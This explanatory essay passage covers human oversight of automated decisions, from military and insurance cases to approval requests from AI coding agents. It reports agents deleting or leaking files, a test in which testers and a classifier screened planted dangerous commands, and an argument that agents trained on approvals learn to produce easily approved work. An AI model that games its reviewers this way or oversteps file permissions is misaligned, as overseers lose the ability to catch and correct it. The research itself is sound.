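On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft from its flight path as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic identification signal, probably because of a fault on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

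A feature attribution would probably not have saved the Tornado. It might have listed the steep descent and the missing reply. Both were real and had driven the classification, so even a faithful list would have supported the mistake. The crew needed information from outside the system, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they did not have complete information about air traffic. The inquiry also found that the army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

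A well-calibrated confidence estimate might have helped more. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine enemy ballistic missile attacks. An estimate that accounted for how rare missiles were would have been low. But the designers had made the classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so a score based only on those criteria could have been high even though the classification was wrong.

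In *'Lavender'*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of suspected militants in Gaza as targets, with little human oversight. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* explains that such systems rank people by their likelihood of belonging to a militant group. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. Officers did not have to examine the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence, according to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024).

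The reported error rate was 10%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the examples of a man with the same name as a Hamas member and a person who had inherited a phone number. Checking a target's sex would miss most such errors. The Israeli military disputes this account of the review, saying that the system's data is only advisory and that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law (The Conversation). Both accounts may be accurate if analysts departed from the rule in practice, but there is no public log of the approvals to confirm this.

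Twenty seconds is four times as long as the Siemens inspectors typically spent on a circuit board, but the inspectors had a reference photograph that could settle most cases. An attribution such as "phone number linked to a known operative" could have prompted an officer to ask who now had the phone, but to answer that, the officer would have needed access to the intelligence and probably far more than 20 seconds. It is not publicly known whether officers saw a score or any reasons on screen.

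In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx software compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company accepted it. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches, and former Cigna doctors said they did so without opening the patients' files.

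Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, matches codes without using AI, and runs only after patients have received their care. If Cigna's description is right, "the procedure and the diagnosis did not match" was a simple and entirely faithful explanation of why the software rejected a claim. Judging whether the patient had needed the test required the medical record. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a doctor can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, so a better explanation could have made a difference only if Cigna had also changed how its doctors worked.

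At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff see a computed risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. A software fault made some of these scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow the system when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the county's records, so people can catch errors without an attribution if they have independent information and time to use it.

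### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many people now approve automated actions every day because they use coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Before a risky step, the agent typically displays a permission request showing the command. A long task can produce hundreds of these requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

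These counts do not show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions used it. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, start in a mode that skips permission requests. The two figures cover different products and periods, but their similarity is a reason not to treat the 80 reports as proof that automatic approval causes more harm.

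The 31 unclear requests did not adequately explain what the user was being asked to approve. A user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent run such commands on a protected layer, then showing the user which files changed before any change becomes permanent. Their system blocks sensitive, irreversible actions, such as reading a password file, until the user decides. A list of changed files is more useful to an overseer than a list of influences on the agent's choice, because it describes the consequences she has to accept or refuse.

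#### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like the 95% agreement rate in the VioGén audit, this figure alone does not prove inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task, but the two rates are hard to compare, since a user may reject a safe plan simply because she prefers another design.

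The company therefore ran a test with known errors. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The same commands went to "auto mode", a classifier that decides for the user which actions to block.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
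| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve every action would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. Testers might have been more alert if they had seen fewer requests, since they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

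Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for "clearly dangerous" commands. The danger was visible in the text, so these testers lacked attention more than information, and another line of explanation in the request might not have helped them.

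Developers' own accounts are more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that answering a request every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

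In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. In effect, they choose what to review closely based on the possible harm instead of the model's confidence. That is sensible if the harm is visible in the request, but Zhong and colleagues found that a harmful command can look innocent.

Users also rely less on approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions. The Decoder reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have moved from approving single steps to watching the whole task. But people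 who reach 750 sessions are not typical of those who start, and an interruption does not show that the agent was about to make a mistake.

### Who uses explanations at work

Feature attributions have mostly served machine-learning engineers rather than overseers. Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most of the explanations in use went to engineers, who used them to debug their models, and that few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. Engineers have time to check a suspicious attribution, but Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found in the same year that data scientists often trusted attribution displays too much, and that few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

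Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a US hospital who used AI tools that gave results without reasons. Only the radiologists in the lung cancer department regularly took the results into account, by working out how each one related to their own reading of the image. Those in the other two departments largely disregarded the AI when it disagreed with them. This suggests that experts want reasons they can compare with their own, but it does not show that a heatmap would supply them.

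Many coding agents display a running account of their reasoning. Two thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they checked these accounts or other logs, but 42% sometimes cut this short because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. In the same survey, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Such a record is useful after an incident even if nobody can keep up with it while the agent runs.

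#### Designing the overseer's screen

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests, and then to design a better screen. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. They later preferred to focus on a subset, such as unusual answers or students who had narrowly failed.

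Three of the four groups added confidence scores to their designs, and three added highlights to the parts of an answer that had decided the grade. One participant wanted to start where the AI's confidence was lowest, "where they need me most". The participants had come up with the review band on their own, and their version had the same main weakness, because this order would leave the AI's confident mistakes until last. The workshops recorded what overseers wanted but did not test whether the designs helped them find wrong grades. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests that what overseers want can differ from what helps them.

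A later study with several of the same researchers followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI learning assistant held conversations with 159 statistics students, and each tutor reviewed at least five of these conversations a week and wrote comments on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive, and in the first workshop almost all said they could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

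After about two months, Faas and colleagues introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, and a one-time update of the assistant based on the tutors' comments. The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page but remained unsure whether their work mattered. The researchers concluded that an interface cannot make up for a missing link between the overseer's corrections and the system's behaviour. None of the changes was a confidence estimate or a feature attribution, and the researchers recorded how the tutors experienced the job, not how many faulty replies they caught.

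### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job of overseeing AI weakens the abilities it requires. Their argument builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation takes away an operator's routine practice and leaves her with only the rare, difficult cases. It runs as follows:

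1. An agent produces more steps and text than a person can examine, and keeps asking for approval.
2. The person falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or any code that passes its tests.
3. Because she no longer does the task herself, she loses the skill to judge it, or never acquires it.
4. When a serious error occurs, she is less able to notice it than she was before.
5. If developers train the agent on her approvals, it learns to produce work that is easy to approve, which makes careful review rarer still.

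Evidence for the second step is fairly strong. The testers' falling catch rate fits it, as do practitioners' admissions that they became less careful. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* and also concluded that operators review an agent's output less critically as it proves useful, though this was a judgement rather than a measurement. Inattention differs from lost skill, however, because a tired reviewer may recover after a break but one who has forgotten how to do the task will need practice.

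The best evidence for lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people may just have been making less effort at the time, and their task did not involve overseeing a system.

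Other observations count against a general decline. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, and the staff in Allegheny County kept overriding wrong scores while using the tool in their daily work. Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while it is working, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. This is plausible, but their evidence on agents consists largely of developers' own reports. The fifth step could happen, but they do not show that it has happened in a deployed system.

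Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations are part of the solution but doubt they are enough, because an explanation helps only someone who still has the attention and knowledge to question it. They recommend that organisations also schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and test them with planted errors, which the EDPS also proposes. They acknowledge that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

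Planted errors would also let a bank test the argument on its own staff. If one in every 200 of the analyst's cases were a planted error, she would see about 29 in a shift of 5,760 cases and 576 in a month of 20 shifts. That is enough to estimate her catch rate to within about four percentage points. If the bank also randomly assigned half its analysts to decide cases without the model one day a week, it could learn within months whether catch rates were falling and whether practice prevented the decline.
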